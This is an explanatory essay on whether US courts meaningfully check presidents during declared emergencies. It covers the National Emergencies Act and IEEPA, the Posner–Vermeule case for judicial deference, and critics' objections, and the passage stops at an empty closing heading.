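# Whether Courts Meaningfully Check Executives During Declared Emergencies

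## What is a declared emergency, and what counts as a court checking one?

A declared emergency is a formal finding by an executive that a crisis exists, which gives the executive powers it does not otherwise have. Many legal systems allow such declarations because a war or an epidemic may require faster action than ordinary lawmaking allows. They are also easy to abuse, since the person who declares the emergency is usually the one who gains the powers. Courts are among the few institutions that could stop such abuse, but lawyers and political scientists disagree about whether judges do stop it and whether they should try.

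In many countries, the constitution lets a head of state suspend rights by declaring an emergency. Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that a US president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress rather than the Constitution. Congress has passed many statutes granting powers that a president can use only after declaring an emergency, so legal disputes over American emergencies are very often about what a statute permits.

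### How a president declares one

The procedure comes from the National Emergencies Act of 1976. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee set out to study what would happen if Congress ended the one emergency it knew to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the committee discovered that there were four, including one that President Nixon had declared over a postal strike. The 1976 law set rules for new declarations and, after a two-year delay, cancelled the powers from the old ones.

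To declare an emergency, the president signs a proclamation or executive order, publishes it in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) and sends it to Congress. Nobody has to approve the declaration. The president must also name the statutes that the government will use, either in the declaration or in a later order, before any emergency powers become available. The Act, as codified in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, does not define an emergency or give the courts any part in declaring or ending one.

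President George W. Bush's proclamation of September 14, 2001 shows how little a declaration needs to contain. In one sentence, Bush declared an emergency because of the attacks on New York and the Pentagon and the threat of more. In the next, he listed nine sections of two titles of the federal code by number. He then added that the proclamation created no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. This does not bar a lawsuit under the Constitution or a statute, but a challenger cannot base one on the proclamation itself.

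A president's crisis powers come from laws other than the National Emergencies Act, and they extend even to waiving the rules on disposing of garbage at sea, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts nearly 100 provisions that require only a declaration. Two statutes matter most when a president wants to act against private business. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad freeze property and block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign person has an interest. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies put national defense orders ahead of their other customers, allocate scarce materials, and pay to expand domestic production. Much of the Defense Production Act needs no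 declared emergency, although a declaration lifts some limits on how the government may invest in industry.

In a recent example, President Trump signed Executive Order 14420, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), on August 26, 2026. The order rests on IEEPA. Willrich (2026) reports in *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* that it allows the secretary of energy to prohibit transactions with foreign entities that the government considers a security risk. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) that the administration's reasons include artificial intelligence and data centers, which have made the grid more important and an attack on it more damaging.

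A president does not always need a new declaration, however, because an existing emergency can support new measures years later, on subjects that nobody had in mind at the start. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a running list kept by a law and policy institute, records President Biden's 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence as an amendment to an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

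### Why emergencies seldom end

An emergency ends if the president proclaims it over, if Congress enacts a joint resolution ending it, or if the president does not publish a renewal notice in the 90 days before its anniversary. The drafters of the Act presumably hoped the annual deadline would force presidents to reconsider. In practice, renewal is nearly a formality. A single notice of January 12, 2026, extended five declarations (posted by the American Immigration Lawyers Association as *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies*, 2026). In December 2026 the White House renewed an emergency over the global drug trade when overdose deaths had fallen 14%, according to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026).

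The oldest emergency still in effect is the one President Carter declared in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the declaration, and Little (2025) observes that the United States has therefore been under some declared emergency continuously for more than four decades. Bush's 2001 declaration also remains in effect, and Zhang (2026) reports its latest extension in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*.

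The Brennan Center listed 91 declarations as of June 24, 2026, and its renewal notes imply that 51 of them were still in force. The August order on the electrical grid makes 52, assuming the president renewed every emergency that has come due since June. Most are sanctions programs under IEEPA, which affect few people inside the United States. Declarations have become more frequent. From 1981 to the start of 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, and Trump declared that many in the first month of his second term, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review (2025). Diamond finds a similar jump in orders that invoke emergency powers other than IEEPA, with roughly as many in one year as any earlier president issued in a whole presidency. That count includes any order or proclamation containing the word "emergency", which is a crude measure, but the gap is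 too wide for the method alone to explain.

The 1976 Act was meant to let Congress check the president by ending an emergency through a concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot overrule the executive in that way. Two years later Congress rewrote the Act to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

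In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the required two-thirds. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, but Trump vetoed it and the override failed again. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 such resolutions introduced under the Act by February 2025, only one of which had become law. That one ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, three years after the declaration.

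Congress's own practices, as well as the veto, make it harder to end an emergency. The Act directs each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency, but Congress has come to read this as optional. The Act also sets deadlines meant to force a vote once a member has introduced a resolution, but House majorities of both parties have suspended them. When Representative Paul Gosar introduced a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency in 2021, the House adopted a rule exempting it from the deadlines. Gosar introduced an identical resolution two days later, and the House then exempted every resolution on the subject.

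Such maneuvers can fail. In February 2026 three Republicans joined all the Democrats to defeat an extension of a similar ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026). The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. Fortune (2026) called the vote largely symbolic because undoing the policy would have required Trump's support. Four months later, the Brennan Center's list did not indicate that the emergency had ended. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, complains that presidents treat powers meant for unexpected crises as "blank checks". If Congress can rarely revoke those powers, limiting them falls mostly to judges.

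### What a court can review

Suppose a power company has ordered transformers from a foreign supplier, and the secretary of energy forbids the purchase under the August 2026 order. The company can sue on several different grounds, and judges do not treat them all the same way.

A challenger could attack the declaration itself by arguing that no emergency exists, because the danger to the grid is no greater than the year before. Diamond, who wants tougher judicial review, reports that courts often decline to hear such arguments on the ground that they raise a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches.

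Or the company could concede the emergency and argue that the statute does not authorise the measure, perhaps because IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the transformers and none remains. Courts are much more willing to decide this kind of question, and the Supreme Court struck down Trump's IEEPA tariffs in February 2026 because the statute did not authorise them. But this argument depends on the statute setting limits. If the only condition for using a power is that the president has declared an emergency, a judge who will not examine the declaration may have nothing else to review. Diamond's example is a waiver in the Defense Production Act, which Trump made available by declaring an "energy emergency" in January 2025.

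The company might also argue that the measure violates a constitutional right, even if the statute allows it. For example, it might say that the government has taken its property without compensation or a fair hearing. If a court holds that Congress never authorised a measure, Congress can pass a new law and the president can try again, but a new law does not help if the court holds that the measure violates a constitutional right.

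Finally, the remedy matters. A court that finds the ban unlawful might block it at once, suspend its own ruling while the government appeals, or award money. If a company wins after two years but the supplier has long since sold the transformers to somebody else, the company still does not get them. A vote in Congress to end the emergency might not have helped the company either, because ending an emergency under the 1976 Act does not undo what the government has already done.

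A court defers when it accepts the executive's judgment on a question it could have decided for itself. It can defer completely on whether an emergency exists and not at all on what a statute means, so "the courts deferred" is incomplete unless it specifies the question. A judge who weighs the evidence independently and concludes that the government is right has not deferred. The government wins either way, and deference and agreement can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

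### Five tests of a meaningful check

A ruling against a president is the most visible sign of a check, but it is neither sufficient nor, in every case, necessary. It is more useful to ask five things:

1. Does the court hear the case? Judges can dispose of a challenge without deciding it, for example by holding that the challenger has suffered no injury of the right kind or that the question is political.
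2. Does it rule while the measure still matters? A judgment that arrives after the government has released the detainees or lifted the ban may guide later courts, but it does little for the people whom the measure affected.
3. Does it rule against the executive? It need not do so every time, since many emergency measures are lawful. A court that never does so over a long run of cases, weak government cases included, gives little evidence of checking anyone.
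4. Does the executive obey, and refrain from doing the same thing under another law? With so many emergency provisions on the books, a president who loses under one statute can often reach for a second.
5. Does the prospect of review change what executives attempt? Government lawyers who expect to lose in court may talk a president out of a measure or narrow it beforehand.

Deterrence is the hardest of these to observe, because a measure that nobody attempts produces no lawsuit. A tally of rulings could therefore make courts look weaker than they are. It could also make them look stronger, if judges strike down a few clumsy measures while the government learns to write orders that judges will leave in place.

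### Two disagreements that run together

The standard names for the two sides come from *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule 2003). On the accommodation view, constitutional limits should loosen in an emergency and courts should defer more than in normal times. On the strict view, the same constitutional rules apply in an emergency, even if the facts lead to different results. For example, a curfew that would be indefensible on a quiet night might be lawful during a riot. Posner and Vermeule were attacking the strict view, so its supporters did not choose the label, but the definitions are fair enough to use.

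Both are views about what courts should do, which is a separate question from whether courts do in fact defer. Two people can agree that judges nearly always give way in a crisis and disagree about whether that is good. Someone can also favor deference and complain that recent courts have shown too little of it. The factual question depends on case records, statistics and the experience of other countries. The normative question depends more on who is more likely to make the worse mistake under pressure, a president whom no judge will stop or a judge who stops a president without understanding the danger.

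## Why do some scholars say courts should defer in an emergency?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, then law professors at the University of Chicago, published *Accommodating Emergencies* two years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Bush administration was holding foreigners and some American citizens as enemy combatants, and many law professors wanted judges to step in. Posner and Vermeule argued that judges should mostly stay out. They thought presidents make mistakes in emergencies, but no more than at other times. They also argued that judges cannot tell the mistakes from the sound decisions, so judicial intervention does not improve policy on average and may make it worse. They expanded the argument into a book, *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which is probably still the fullest defense of the accommodation view.

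### The tradeoff thesis

The book begins its argument with a graph, which Blackman (2011) describes in *The Social Cost Frontier*. The horizontal axis shows liberty, the vertical axis shows security, and a curve marks the most security a government can provide at each level of liberty. Posner and Vermeule call this curve the security–liberty frontier. A government on the frontier can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. A government inside it could have more of both by changing its policy, as Vermeule (2014) explains in *Security and Liberty*. For example, an airport that confiscates nail scissors but leaves cockpit doors unlocked is probably inside the frontier.

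The best point on the graph's frontier depends on how much people value each good and on how dangerous the world is. Suppose a government has four options for airport security. If it does nothing, the expected harm from attacks is 40 units a year in calm times and 200 once terrorists begin to target airlines. These numbers are invented, and lost liberty is measured on the same scale.

| Policy | Cost to liberty | Share of harm prevented | Total cost, calm | Total cost, emergency |
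|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0% | 40 | 200 |
| Spot checks | 10 | 50% | 30 | 110 |
| Search everyone | 30 | 75% | 40 | 80 |
| Search everyone and detain on suspicion | 70 | 90% | 74 | 90 |

In calm times the best policy is spot checks, which take away 10 units of liberty and leave 20 units of harm. When the threat rises, spot checks leave 100 units of harm, and searching everyone becomes the better choice. Detention is still excessive, so the emergency doesn't justify every restriction. If the threat recedes, the government should go back to spot checks. Someone who weighs liberty three times as heavily would choose no checks in calm times and spot checks in the emergency. A government that searched everyone so carelessly that it prevented only half the harm would be inside the frontier, since spot checks prevent as much harm with a third of the loss of liberty.

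Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, attribute much of the public support for tighter security after the September 11 attacks to a recalculation of costs and benefits. In their account, airline security had assumed that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly a plane. The attacks disproved both assumptions and showed that better security might save thousands of lives, where people had expected hundreds.

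The frontier is hard to attack partly because it claims so little. Few people would deny that liberty and security sometimes conflict. In Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), a law blog's debate about the book, the introductory post calls the frontier's existence "unassailable", and Vermeule maintains that none of the many critiques has undermined the thesis. Blackman quotes Vermeule describing the frontier as an "expository device" and not an empirical claim about security policy. It matters to judges only if real governments are on it or close to it. If a government is well inside, a judge can strike down a useless restriction without any loss of security.

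Posner and Vermeule therefore also assume that the government is "rational" and "well-functioning". They mean that it makes no systematic errors of judgment, tries to serve the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after a crisis as to restrict it during one. It can still get individual decisions wrong. Davies, in a review of their book *Terror in the Balance*, explains that they expect these errors to be random, so that policy is accurate on average. In their view, a decision to restrict liberty for security is no more likely to be wrong than a decision to build a highway.

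Posner and Vermeule reject three reasons critics give for thinking that governments err toward too much restriction in a crisis: officials panic, majorities sacrifice minorities, and emergency powers outlast the emergency. They argue, among other things, that a burst of new restrictions after an attack does not prove that anybody overreacted. Lawson, in *Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times* (2007), a sympathetic essay on their book, offers the analogy of a law firm that incurs 25% more sanctions from judges than the year before. The firm may have become reckless, or it may have been too timid until then. Similarly, a country that adds restrictions after an attack may have had too little security before it.

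### Why judges would not improve matters

Posner and Vermeule argue that even if governments make random errors, judges are badly placed to catch them. The executive has intelligence agencies, can act quickly and can keep secrets, while judges are generalists who learn about a threat from the lawyers in front of them. Posner and Vermeule think judicial independence makes this worse, because the insulation that protects judges from politics also cuts them off from information, especially about new dangers. They accept that a judge may sometimes assess a threat better than the government does, but they attribute this to luck.

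Emergencies also keep judges from reasoning from earlier cases, as they usually do. As Lawson points out, the campaign against al-Qaeda had little in common with the Cold War, which had little in common with the Second World War. The threat is just as new to executive officials, but they can experiment and change course more easily than a court, which has to fit the threat into old rules.

A judge's mistakes also do more harm in an emergency. Lawson compares wrongly requiring a warrant for a drug raid with wrongly requiring one before agents break up a plot to destroy buildings in New York. Even when the government wins, the case may have delayed a measure whose timing was critical.

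In the airport example, suppose a judge suspects that a measure goes one step too far, and blocking it would move the government to the next milder option in the table. In calm times, rightly blocking universal searches saves 10 units and wrongly blocking spot checks loses 10, so it makes sense to intervene whenever the judge is more likely right than wrong. In the emergency, rightly blocking detention still saves 10 units, but wrongly blocking universal searches loses 30, so the judge needs to be more than 75% sure.

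However, this result depends on the government's errors staying small. If the government went beyond detention to a measure that took away 150 units of liberty and prevented 95% of the harm, the total loss would be 160 units. A judge who pushed the government back to detention would reduce that loss by 70. If wrongly blocking a justified measure still loses 30 units, the judge should intervene when more than 30% sure. Posner and Vermeule's case for deference therefore requires both that judicial errors be harmful and that governments not make much larger errors in emergencies than in normal times.

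Posner and Vermeule also doubt that Congress would do better than the courts. Many lawyers believe that judges should be more skeptical of a president who acts alone than of one who acts under a statute, but *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* (2006) questions even that. Their 2004 article gives a second reason for deference. Courts may sense that the public is more united in an emergency and more attentive to the common good, which makes the political failures judges normally guard against less likely. Their examples of what crises can achieve include the abolition of slavery during the Civil War and Social Security during the Great Depression. But emergencies also produced the internment of Japanese Americans, and a list of good outcomes doesn't show how often the outcome is good.

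One objection is that these arguments assume a competent president. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, Posner answered in the online debate about the book that the balance of power between the branches should depend on the strengths and weaknesses of the presidency as an institution, whatever people think of the incumbent. Lawson's analysis complicates this answer. He argues that the case for emergency deference is "epistemological", meaning that a judge gives weight to the executive's conclusion because it is good evidence of the right answer. How good that evidence is depends on the methods and past record of whoever reached the conclusion. If officials have ignored their own experts, their superior access to information is a poor reason to defer to them.

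### What they advise and what they predict

Posner and Vermeule advise judges who decide constitutional claims in an emergency to uphold any measure that has a rational basis. This is the most lenient test in American law, and the government passes it if a reasonable person could think the measure serves a legitimate purpose. Strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and restricts the right no more than necessary.

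In their 2003 article, Posner and Vermeule describe two ways for a court to be more deferential. It could first decide whether an emergency exists and, if so, switch from strict scrutiny to the rational-basis test. Or it could keep the ordinary test and treat the government's reasons as more compelling in a crisis, with or without a formal declaration. They have no preference between the two, because the public argument is about how much judges should defer, not how the test is worded. The choice could still matter in practice, because the first method requires a judge to find that an emergency exists, and a court that left that question to the president would let the president choose the test.

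Their advice to defer applies less to challenges under a statute. Judges have no access to secret intelligence about a foreign threat, but they don't usually need it to decide whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorises tariffs. That is a question of statutory interpretation, in which judges have more expertise than the executive.

Davies shares their trust in the executive's motives but wants somewhat more from judges. Under this proposal, courts would make sure the executive has a reasonable explanation for its actions, as they do when reviewing the ordinary work of federal agencies. In rational-basis review, by contrast, a court can uphold a measure for a reason the government never gave. Having to explain a measure might improve it, even if the judge then accepts almost any sensible explanation.

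Besides giving this advice, Posner and Vermeule predict that courts will defer anyway while an emergency is "in full flower", as they have in the past. Nobody can test this prediction without an independent way to tell when an emergency is in full flower. Otherwise, whenever a court rules against a president, a defender of the theory can say that the worst must have been over. Lawson adds that deferential courts won't necessarily rule for the government more often. If a president expects deference and attempts more extreme measures, the government could lose a larger share of its cases even though judges have become more lenient.

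### Which premises evidence can test

Evidence can do little to test the idea of a frontier between security and liberty, and it cannot determine how much liberty a given amount of security is worth. But the argument also depends on several claims about how governments and courts behave, and evidence could show that those are false.

Some scholars favor deference partly because they believe governments err no more in emergencies than at other times. Researchers can test this claim by looking at what officials knew when they adopted a measure and whether it later proved useful. If wartime restrictions repeatedly prove to have had little to do with the danger, and officials nearly always err by restricting too much, the errors are not random.

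Whether judges can tell good measures from bad is also a factual question. Posner and Vermeule would be right if the measures that courts blocked had turned out to be necessary about as often as those they upheld, rather than mostly useless. This is hard to check because nobody knows what a blocked measure would have achieved.

The harm from delay varies greatly between emergencies. A week may be critical when agents are searching for a bomb, but it matters much less for a tariff or for sanctions that have been in place for years. *Terror in the Balance* is about sudden and unfamiliar threats, but many declared emergencies in the United States are neither. The arguments from speed and novelty offer little support for deference under a declaration that presidents have renewed every year since 1979.

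### Other defenders of restraint

Richard Posner, Eric's father and a federal appeals judge at the time, reached similar conclusions by a different method in *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006). He held that judges inevitably weigh costs against benefits in hard constitutional cases and should do so openly. A review for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, quotes his test: "whether a particular security measure harms liberty more or less than it promotes safety". Eric Posner and Vermeule would keep judges from weighing liberty against safety because they expect judges to get it wrong, while Richard Posner would let judges try but wants them to be cautious. In a 2007 letter to The New York Review of Books, he explained that most judges know little about national security, and that a constitutional ruling against a counterterrorism measure is almost impossible to change. Congress and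 the president can correct their own mistakes more easily.

Posner's balancing does not always favor the government. Cole's (2007) hostile review, *The Poverty of Posner's Pragmatism*, reports that Posner objected to holding American citizens in military custody inside the United States without access to a court. He also supported a legal ban on torture, very narrowly defined. But he would have allowed computers to screen every phone call and email in the country for suspicious words. Cole objects that nobody can reliably value the two sides of such a comparison, and that the risk of a catastrophic attack outweighs almost anything. He also asks how a measure could ever be undesirable but constitutional if judges and policymakers weigh the same costs and benefits. Posner insisted that it could, citing a ban on extremist Islamic rhetoric, which he thought constitutional but did not favor.

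William Rehnquist, the chief justice from 1986 to 2005, wrote mainly as a historian. His book *All the Laws but One* (1998) takes its title from Abraham Lincoln's defense of suspending habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court examine their detention. Lincoln asked whether the government should let all the laws but one go unexecuted to avoid violating that one. In a speech, *Remarks of Chief Justice William H. Rehnquist* (2000), he observed that courts had largely waited until wars were over to rule in favor of civil liberties, and said that this "may be best for all concerned". He did not think the judges had simply been hostile to liberty. Hugo Black, who championed civil liberties in peacetime, wrote the 1944 opinion upholding the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast and the 1946 opinion against martial law in Hawaii.

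Rehnquist, however, wanted more from judges than Posner and Vermeule do. According to The New Republic's review of *All the Laws but One*, he believed that presidents should generally get approval from Congress before restricting liberty, and that courts should keep their wartime rulings narrow or postpone them. In his words, the laws in wartime are not silent but "speak with a muted voice". He also thought the government had violated the rights of the American citizens it removed from the West Coast, although he defended the removal of Japanese nationals.

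Posner and Vermeule went further in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), arguing that law does little to restrain modern presidents even in normal times, because Congress hands over broad powers and courts rarely have the information or the will to police them. They argued that politics still constrains presidents, who want to win elections, help their party and keep the public's trust, without which they get little done. A president whom voters suspect of bad motives may therefore accept limits voluntarily, for example by appointing members of the other party to senior posts. This argument fills a gap in their earlier book, which assumed a well-motivated government without fully explaining what would keep it that way.

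The later book's claim is also factual, and it is open to doubt in some of the cases that matter most. Voters will not protect an unpopular minority from a measure they support. They also cannot punish what they do not know about, and Posner and Vermeule prefer the executive partly because it can act in secret. Cole makes the same objection to Richard Posner, who counted on publicity to deter officials from misusing the information they collected. Cole notes that most of the abuses of J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until 1972, came to light only years or decades after the damage was done.

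## What do critics say is wrong with the case for deference?

Posner and Vermeule disagree with their critics about how much courts should defer in emergencies, but they do not propose a presidential dictatorship, and few of the critics want judges to treat a war like peacetime. In *The Scope of Deference* (Opinio Juris, 2007), Posner and Vermeule described a scale from 0, government by the executive alone, to 100, government by the legislature alone, and pointed out that nobody in the debate was at either end. The critics can therefore make their case without proving that judges are good at fighting terrorism, but they have to show that presidents make larger or more one-sided mistakes in emergencies than Posner and Vermeule think, or that judges can correct more of those mistakes.

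### Whose liberty, and whose security?

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), objected to the idea that society trades some liberty for security, because often one group loses the liberty and another gains the security. After the September 11 attacks, the government rounded up immigrants and held people without charge. Most Americans lost nothing by this and could hope to be safer. Luban (2014), in *Eight fallacies about liberty and security*, argues more bluntly that exchanging somebody else's rights for your own security is not a trade-off.

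The airport example has the same problem. Searching every passenger reduces liberty by 30 units. If guards instead searched only passengers of one religion, but much more harshly, the loss might also be 30 units, and the two policies would look equal on a graph with a single axis for liberty.

Waldron also complained that governments assume the gain in security without showing it. The loss of liberty is certain and immediate, while the gain is a prediction, and frightened people may settle for the feeling that somebody has done something. A review of *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, the collection in which Waldron reprinted the essay, summarizes his standard as requiring governments to have real predictions of effectiveness before they reduce liberties. Waldron added that restricting liberty usually makes the state more powerful, so people may gain some safety from terrorists but lose some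 safety from officials.

David Cole and Jules Lobel went further in *Less Safe, Less Free* (2007), arguing that the measures adopted after 2001 had left the country less safe overall. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books asks in reply who has become less safe, since that burden may fall unevenly too. *In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) suggests one way a liberty can add to security. When courts exclude evidence the police obtained illegally, officers have less reason to raid innocent people's homes, and the neighbors stay more willing to pass on information.

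Posner and Vermeule can accept much of this. They too oppose a measure that reduces liberty without improving safety, which they would describe as putting the government inside the frontier, but they deny that a judge could recognise one. This is a fair answer to the objection that emergency measures may not work, but a weaker answer to the objection that their burdens fall unequally. On that point, their theory assumes a government that tries to serve the whole population, and Waldron doubts that assumption. A judge also doesn't need secret intelligence to see that a detention order applies only to foreigners.

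### Panic

Critics who doubt that governments serve everyone equally well in a crisis often begin with how fear affects judgment. In a review of *Terror in the Balance*, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin argues that officials and the public, even if they mean well, are unlikely to assess a threat accurately while they are frightened and angry.

Posner and Vermeule answer that fear is just as likely to make people notice a danger they had been ignoring. Vermeule later added that people can panic about their own government. As History News Network's *Libertarian Panics* explains the argument, people overestimate risks that are easy to picture, and a police state is as easy to picture as a terrorist attack. Panic alone therefore doesn't show which way people will err, but its timing probably does. In the weeks after an attack, the attack is what people picture most vividly, and a panic about government abuses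 is more likely after somebody has exposed one.

Mark Tushnet, a constitutional scholar, offered a version of the objection in 2004 that does not depend on panic. Officials may have wanted certain powers for years, and an attack removes the opposition that had stopped them. Reinhardt (2008), then a federal appeals judge, gives an example in *Weakening the Bill of Rights*. He accuses President Clinton of using the Oklahoma City bombing to attach an unrelated provision to an antiterrorism bill. The provision severely limited state prisoners' ability to challenge their convictions and death sentences in federal court.

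Posner and Vermeule reply that politicians also use tricks in normal times, for good purposes and bad, and that an emergency does not make their motives any worse. This may be true, but Tushnet's argument doesn't depend on worse motives. If officials want the same things as before and meet less resistance, they will get more of what they wanted. If they wanted more power, their errors will lean toward giving them more of it. Posner and Vermeule's examples of reforms that came out of crises are a better response, since the old resistance had blocked good measures too.

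### Minorities

In a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court suggested that judges should look more closely at laws that burden minorities who cannot protect themselves through elections. Many lawyers think this argument is especially strong in an emergency, above all for foreigners, who cannot vote.

Posner and Vermeule reject the argument, claiming that democracy fails minorities no more often in emergencies than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct such failures during emergencies. *Democratic Failure and Emergencies*, a note in the Virginia Law Review, reports that they concede minorities may lose out in an emergency, as they do at other times.

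In normal times, judges look more closely at laws that burden a minority because the majority may be treating it unfairly. If that risk is the same in an emergency, judges have reason to keep looking just as closely, so the case for deference depends on the claim that courts do worse in a crisis. A single failure can also do much more harm in an emergency. In peacetime, a majority that treats a minority unfairly may deny it permits or funding, whereas in 1942 the government forced more than 100,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes.

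### The ratchet

The ratchet effect is the claimed tendency of emergency powers to outlast the emergency and accumulate. Bruce Ackerman (2004) feared that each major attack would bring another round of repressive laws, so that even four or five attacks in half a century would devastate civil liberties by 2050.

Posner and Vermeule object that a ratchet needs a mechanism that lets powers rise and stops them from falling, and that critics have not identified one. They think presidents became more powerful mainly because of long-term changes in technology and population. They also argue that the expansion of individual rights may be a trend in the other direction.

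This is a strong reply for constitutional rights, but a much weaker one for powers that Congress grants by statute, where the mechanism is easy to find. A president can declare an emergency alone, but Congress can seldom end one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, blames the *Chadha* ruling for much of the failure of the 1970s reforms. A law journal post from Temple University argues that constitutions abroad have a similar gap, covering how emergencies begin in far more detail than how they end.

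However, a power can last a long time without being excessive. Vermeule (2008) proposes asking whether the executive has received more power than a rational legislature would give it, one that revises its view of the risk as evidence comes in. Such a legislature might well keep a sanctions program for decades. But Trump's border emergency continued in 2019 after both chambers had voted to end it. A majority vote is an imperfect guide to what a rational legislature would do, but it's hard to think of a better observable one.

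### Do emergencies call for rules or for judgment?

Stephen Holmes, a political theorist at New York University's law school, attacks the assumption that executives need a free hand when danger is urgent. He begins with his daughter, who lay in a coma in a hospital after a fall. Two nurses hurried in to give her a transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from the chart, then they swapped and repeated the check. They took the time because people under pressure make fatal mistakes that a simple routine can prevent. Holmes also cites a surgeon's report that bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units fell by two-thirds within three months after a five-step checklist was introduced.

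Holmes argues that defenders of executive discretion confuse urgency with novelty. A house fire is urgent but familiar, and firefighters handle it by following procedures they have practised. The threat of nuclear terrorism was new, but it was going to last for decades, which left plenty of time to consult and reconsider. Holmes recommends rules about what to do in a sudden crisis, such as washing hands, and rules about how to decide in a lasting one, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. For example, the law may be unable to specify in advance when the government can hold a person without charge, but it can specify the steps officials must take, so that the decision is more likely to be reasonable and somebody can reverse it.

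Eric Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, replied that Holmes had the usual analysis backwards. A standard, such as "drive carefully," leaves more to judgment than a rule, such as a speed limit. Rules suit situations that recur, because lawmakers can learn from experience and spread the effort of writing a good rule over many cases. Standards suit unusual situations. Even a rule about hand-washing has exceptions, such as when the tap water is contaminated.

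Posner argued that on September 11 the government did not know how many attackers remained in the country or what they planned, and no protocol covered the situation. It had to write new rules quickly, while the threat continued, and mostly in secret, since terrorists, unlike patients, can exploit a procedure once they know it. Posner added that protocols guide subordinates, but someone at the top has to write and revise them. The Bush administration's protocol for waterboarding prisoners specified even the size of the bench and the height from which interrogators poured the water.

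Posner is more convincing than his critics about the first hours and days of an emergency. But he concedes that the case for deference would be weaker if al-Qaeda attacked again, because the government had learned more about the group in the decade since 2001. By the same reasoning, judges should defer less when a new emergency declaration creates another sanctions program that follows an established pattern.

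The waterboarding protocol seems to me a better example for Holmes than for Posner.

Its instructions were precise, but the executive alone wrote them and could change them, so nobody outside had a chance to object to what they allowed.

Some scholars hope that lawyers inside the executive could give a second opinion without the risk of leaks. The usual candidate is the Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office that advises presidents on whether their plans are lawful. Posner doubts that it can restrain presidents, because they are free to ignore it. In 2011 its head told President Obama that continued military involvement in Libya would violate the War Powers Act, but Obama relied on other officials who disagreed. If Posner is right that presidents' own staff cannot bind them, any binding second opinion has to come from Congress or the courts.

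### Competence and motive

In *Foolish Deference*, a review of *Terror in the Balance*, Huq (2007) accepts that the executive branch is full of experts but sees no reason to believe that presidents will use them well. Huq cites cash that went missing in Iraq and German criminal proceedings against CIA agents who had seized an innocent man. Huq also accuses the Bush administration of using its speed and its control of information to push through policies it had wanted before the 9/11 attacks. Finally, Huq doubts that the government had already eliminated its inefficiencies, since proposals from the 9/11 Commission were still waiting in Congress almost three years after its report.

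A review in The American Conservative makes the harsher charge that presidents routinely invent or exaggerate emergencies. One of its examples is Franklin Roosevelt, who lied about German submarine attacks on American ships to build support for entering the Second World War.

These examples prove less than the reviewers suggest. Posner and Vermeule admit that executives make mistakes, and judges would not have stopped the cash in Iraq from disappearing. The charge of bad motives is more serious, because it concerns which way executives err as well as how often. Posner again relies on voters, who may not see how the government makes counterterrorism policy but will know whether terrorists have killed people.

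Elections give presidents a good reason to prevent attacks but very little reason to avoid useless restrictions. After an attack, voters will blame a president who did too little. If no attack comes, they cannot easily tell whether the restrictions helped, and most of them may not have felt the burden. A president who cares only about reelection can therefore be expected to restrict too much, particularly when the people affected cannot vote. This is probably the most damaging objection to the claim that errors are random, because it doesn't assume that presidents panic or act out of malice.

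Judicial review would still not be justified if judges were hopelessly ignorant about security. Reinhardt, criticising a similar argument by Richard Posner, thinks a judge can learn the facts of a security case as readily as those of a copyright case, if the judge is willing to make the government produce them. Reinhardt adds that judges know more than the executive about how a ruling will affect constitutional rights. Eric Posner expects the government to withhold the information for fear of leaks. But Huq points out that the United States already has a specialised panel of judges for national security warrants, and that Canada's Supreme Court has discussed how courts could gain expertise or use expert advisers. Judges' ignorance is therefore partly a result of how governments design courts. Better information would not make courts faster, so the objection about delay remains.

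### What the critics would do instead

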